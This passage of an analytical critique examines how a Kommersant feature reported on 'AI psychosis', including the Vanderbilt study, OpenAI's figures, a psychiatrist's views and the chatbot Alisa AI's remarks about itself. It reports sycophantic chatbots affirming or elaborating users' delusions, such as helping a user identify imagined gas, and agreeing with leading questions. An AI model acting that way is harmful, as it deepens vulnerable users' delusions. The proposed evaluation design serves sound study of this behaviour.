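Kommersant's word "after" is a bigger problem. According to Лищук, the team checked whether clinicians had noted chatbot use when a patient first arrived with psychotic symptoms, which had already begun by then. If a man starts hearing voices in March, asks ChatGPT about them in April and sees a doctor who records both in May, his chatbot use counts as part of his first episode. Kommersant's wording would mean that he first heard voices after talking to a chatbot.

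Kommersant's list of the chatbot's roles contradicts this opening. There, Kommersant correctly reports that the chatbot usually reinforced ideas that were already distorted, and that in three cases it set off symptoms in a previously healthy person. But the list comes after a subheading stating that talking to a neural network can cause AI psychosis. Further down, the article links to an earlier one on how chatbots drive users "to the psychiatric hospital, prison and the grave".

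The feature also reports that the patients with AI psychosis did not differ from "the rest" on "classic risk factors", meaning hospital stays, prescriptions for psychiatric drugs and suicide attempts. These are mostly signs that someone has already been ill. Family history and cannabis use are better examples of risk factors for psychosis, and the reports on the study give no figures for either. "The rest" is also misleading. The team compared the 28 with the other 45 patients, but the sentence comes straight after a percentage of everyone who received psychiatric care at Vanderbilt, so a reader could easily think the comparison was with more than 215,000 others. The two groups were too small to rule out even fairly large differences.

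The news summary makes that misunderstanding almost unavoidable because it leaves out the 73 patients and mentions "other groups" without explaining who was in them. Readers could conclude that AI psychosis affects people with no more psychiatric history than anyone else.

Kommersant also calls the study the first large-scale one and writes that earlier evidence consisted of individual clinical cases. But the Danish team had already searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, as NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) reported in February. Psychiatric News also overlooked that work, describing the existing evidence as limited to case reports and simulated exchanges. The Vanderbilt preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, states more carefully that "few systematic analyses exist".

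### Patients compared with messages

Kommersant writes that the Vanderbilt rate of 0.013% "echoes" OpenAI's estimate that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The similarity is a coincidence, because the Vanderbilt figure is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of messages.

If every ChatGPT user sent twice as many messages about homework and recipes, OpenAI's figure would fall by half, but the number of people who are ill and the Vanderbilt rate would stay the same.

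OpenAI gave its estimate for weekly users, 0.07%, in the same sentence. If Kommersant had used that figure, which at least counts people, it would have found no similarity.

### Roman Suleimanov's view

Kommersant asked a Russian psychiatrist, Roman Suleimanov, an associate professor at RUDN University in Moscow, for his opinion. He said that a neural network cannot turn a healthy person into a paranoiac from nothing, but he also thinks that current language models, especially free versions, have enormous clinical defects.

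The records cannot disprove Suleimanov's first claim, although the three catalyst cases seem to contradict it. The Vanderbilt raters judged that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in three people who had been healthy, but a record with no psychiatric history shows only that nobody had documented an illness. All three could still have been vulnerable. One might have had a parent with schizophrenia, for example, or smoked cannabis for years without telling a doctor.

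But the same reply would work for any patient, which makes his claim very hard to test. If becoming psychotic counts as proof of a hidden vulnerability, then by definition no healthy person can become psychotic, with or without a chatbot. Karthik Sarma's more cautious version, that this is unlikely but can't be ruled out, is easier to defend. Suleimanov's claim is also less reassuring than it sounds, because people often don't know they are vulnerable.

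His criticism that chatbots break a basic rule for treating patients with delusions has more support. The rule is to keep a distance by neither arguing with the delusion nor playing along. If a patient says the neighbours are pumping gas into her flat, a clinician might answer that this must be frightening and ask how she has been sleeping. A sycophantic chatbot might instead help her identify the gas. In controlled experiments, several widely used models played along with delusions in this way.

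OpenAI follows a different rule, which is that ChatGPT should avoid affirming beliefs that have no basis in reality, but it does not forbid disagreement. In an example OpenAI published, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and ChatGPT answers, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." The reply is kind and directs him to help, but it would break the rule as Suleimanov states it because it disputes the delusion. Nobody has shown which approach works better in a chatbot.

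Suleimanov also said that chatbots invent convincing facts, which a vulnerable person then builds into a delusion. This resembles the co-author role, which was very rare in the Vanderbilt records but is easier to find in published chat logs.

The poor ratings of ChatGPT's free version in Shen and Jutla's experiment support Suleimanov's remark about free versions, but they are not evidence about free Russian chatbots. The Washington Times (2026) reported that ChatGPT's free version was the most likely to "affirm unstable thinking", although the clinicians rated only how appropriate the replies were.

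### The companies' silence and the chatbot's answer

Alisa AI is a chatbot from Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine. Yandex encourages people to talk to Alisa AI about their feelings, so how it answers a person with delusions is a practical question for the company. In June 2026, Yandex added characters to the Alisa chat, including Стрессобой (roughly "Stress Fighter"), with whom users can discuss their worries, according to BFM.ru's *«Яндекс» предложил пользователям ИИ-друзей* (2026). In July, iXBT.com's *Обсудить планы или выговориться* (2026) reported that Yandex was inviting users to chat with Alisa AI about their plans or to get things off their chest.

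Kommersant asked Yandex and Sberbank, which makes the chatbot GigaChat, for data, but neither company replied. The feature mentions the request right after OpenAI's estimate, so the newspaper presumably wanted similar figures for the Russian chatbots. The companies' silence is not evidence that their chatbots are dangerous or that they have no figures, since they may not have wanted to discuss the subject with a newspaper.

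Kommersant also asked Alisa AI itself about the subject. According to the feature's opening, the chatbot "admitted" that it had no mechanism that would make it refuse to play along with a user who has delusional beliefs. Yandex's product generated this statement, and nobody at Yandex had confirmed it. A reader who skims the article could easily think the company had made the admission.

Two page descriptions add to the confusion. According to the one for the news summary, "experts and Alisa AI" commented on the risks, as if the chatbot were another specialist. The one for the feature attributes to experts the view that chatbots can worsen delusions because they have no mechanism for refusing to play along, although this began as one chatbot's remark about itself.

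### Why a chatbot is a poor witness to its own design

Alisa AI's admission of a fault is weaker evidence than a person's. We usually believe people who admit a fault because they know the facts and have a reason to hide them, and neither applies to Alisa AI. A language model writes a plausible continuation of the conversation and cannot look up how its developers trained it. Its answer may draw on what people have written about chatbots in general, much of which is about their tendency to agree with users.

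Some safeguards are also outside the model. OpenAI, for instance, reported in October 2025 that it had begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Those other models would not necessarily have any information about this. Yandex could have a similar system, or a filter that checks messages before Alisa AI receives them, and the chatbot might still deny that it existed.

The wording of the question could also have affected Alisa AI's answer, but Kommersant's paraphrase does not include the question. If a journalist asks a leading question, such as "So nothing stops you from agreeing with a delusional user?", a sycophantic chatbot will tend to agree. The same chatbot might also have agreed that it had strong protections for vulnerable users if asked to confirm that.

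Even a true statement about a "mechanism" would reveal little about what the chatbot does. Developers can train a model on examples of good replies until it usually declines to confirm delusions, without adding a separate part that forces it to refuse. It would then be true that the model has no such mechanism. Another chatbot might have a filter that misses most delusional messages.

OpenAI's results show how much such updates can change a model's behaviour. Its automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations found that 92% of replies from an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard, compared with 27% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, a 39% reduction in undesired replies. The two comparisons used different models and different graders, and OpenAI was evaluating its own product. Still, both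 measured what the models wrote, which the models could not have done by describing themselves.

A chatbot's description of itself is sometimes informative. Companies often give a chatbot hidden instructions at the start of a conversation, for example, and it may repeat them accurately if asked. Alisa AI's statement could also be true, since many other chatbots have played along with delusions in experiments. But those experiments are a better reason to suspect that Alisa AI does so than its answer to a newspaper.

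### What would be better evidence

Yandex does not seem to have published any tests of how Alisa AI answers people with delusions. It does pay outside researchers to find security flaws in its AI products, including Alisa, which it calls Alice in English. But the rules page, *AI / ML Security*, excludes "ethical issues", so someone who found that Alisa confirmed users' delusions would probably earn nothing. Yandex may handle such reports elsewhere or have unpublished internal rules.

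Russia's AI Alliance, an industry association, also has a 2024 declaration on the responsible development and use of generative AI. Such a declaration can commit companies to general principles, but it is not evidence of how a particular chatbot replies to a frightened user.

The simplest way to test Alisa AI is to send it delusional messages and read the replies, which Kommersant could have done in an afternoon. Another Russian newspaper, Izvestia, had already run a similar test on foreign chatbots. For *Доверяй, но проверяй* (2026), published in August, it tested how ChatGPT and Claude responded to anxiety and signs of mental disorder.

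A proper study could follow the design of *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, which paired 79 psychotic statements with 79 ordinary ones. Russian-speaking psychiatrists would write the statements, because a literal translation from English might sound odd for reasons unrelated to psychosis. The researchers would send them to both the standard Alisa AI and Стрессобой through the app the public uses, and include GigaChat for comparison. The ordinary statements would show whether a chatbot treats harmless remarks as signs of illness.

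The psychiatrists would then rate the replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them. They should record separately whether a reply confirmed the delusion, added to it, disputed it or encouraged the user to seek help, because a single score would not show the difference between Suleimanov's rule and OpenAI's. Even with OpenAI's detailed guidance, clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time, so several raters should judge each reply.

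If Alisa AI confirmed the delusion in 40 of 79 replies, its true rate for messages like these would probably be between 40 and 61%. If it confirmed none, the rate could still be as high as about 4%, which would mean a lot of replies on a service with many users. The researchers should also send each message several times and repeat the test within long conversations, where some chatbots become much more likely to go along with a delusion.
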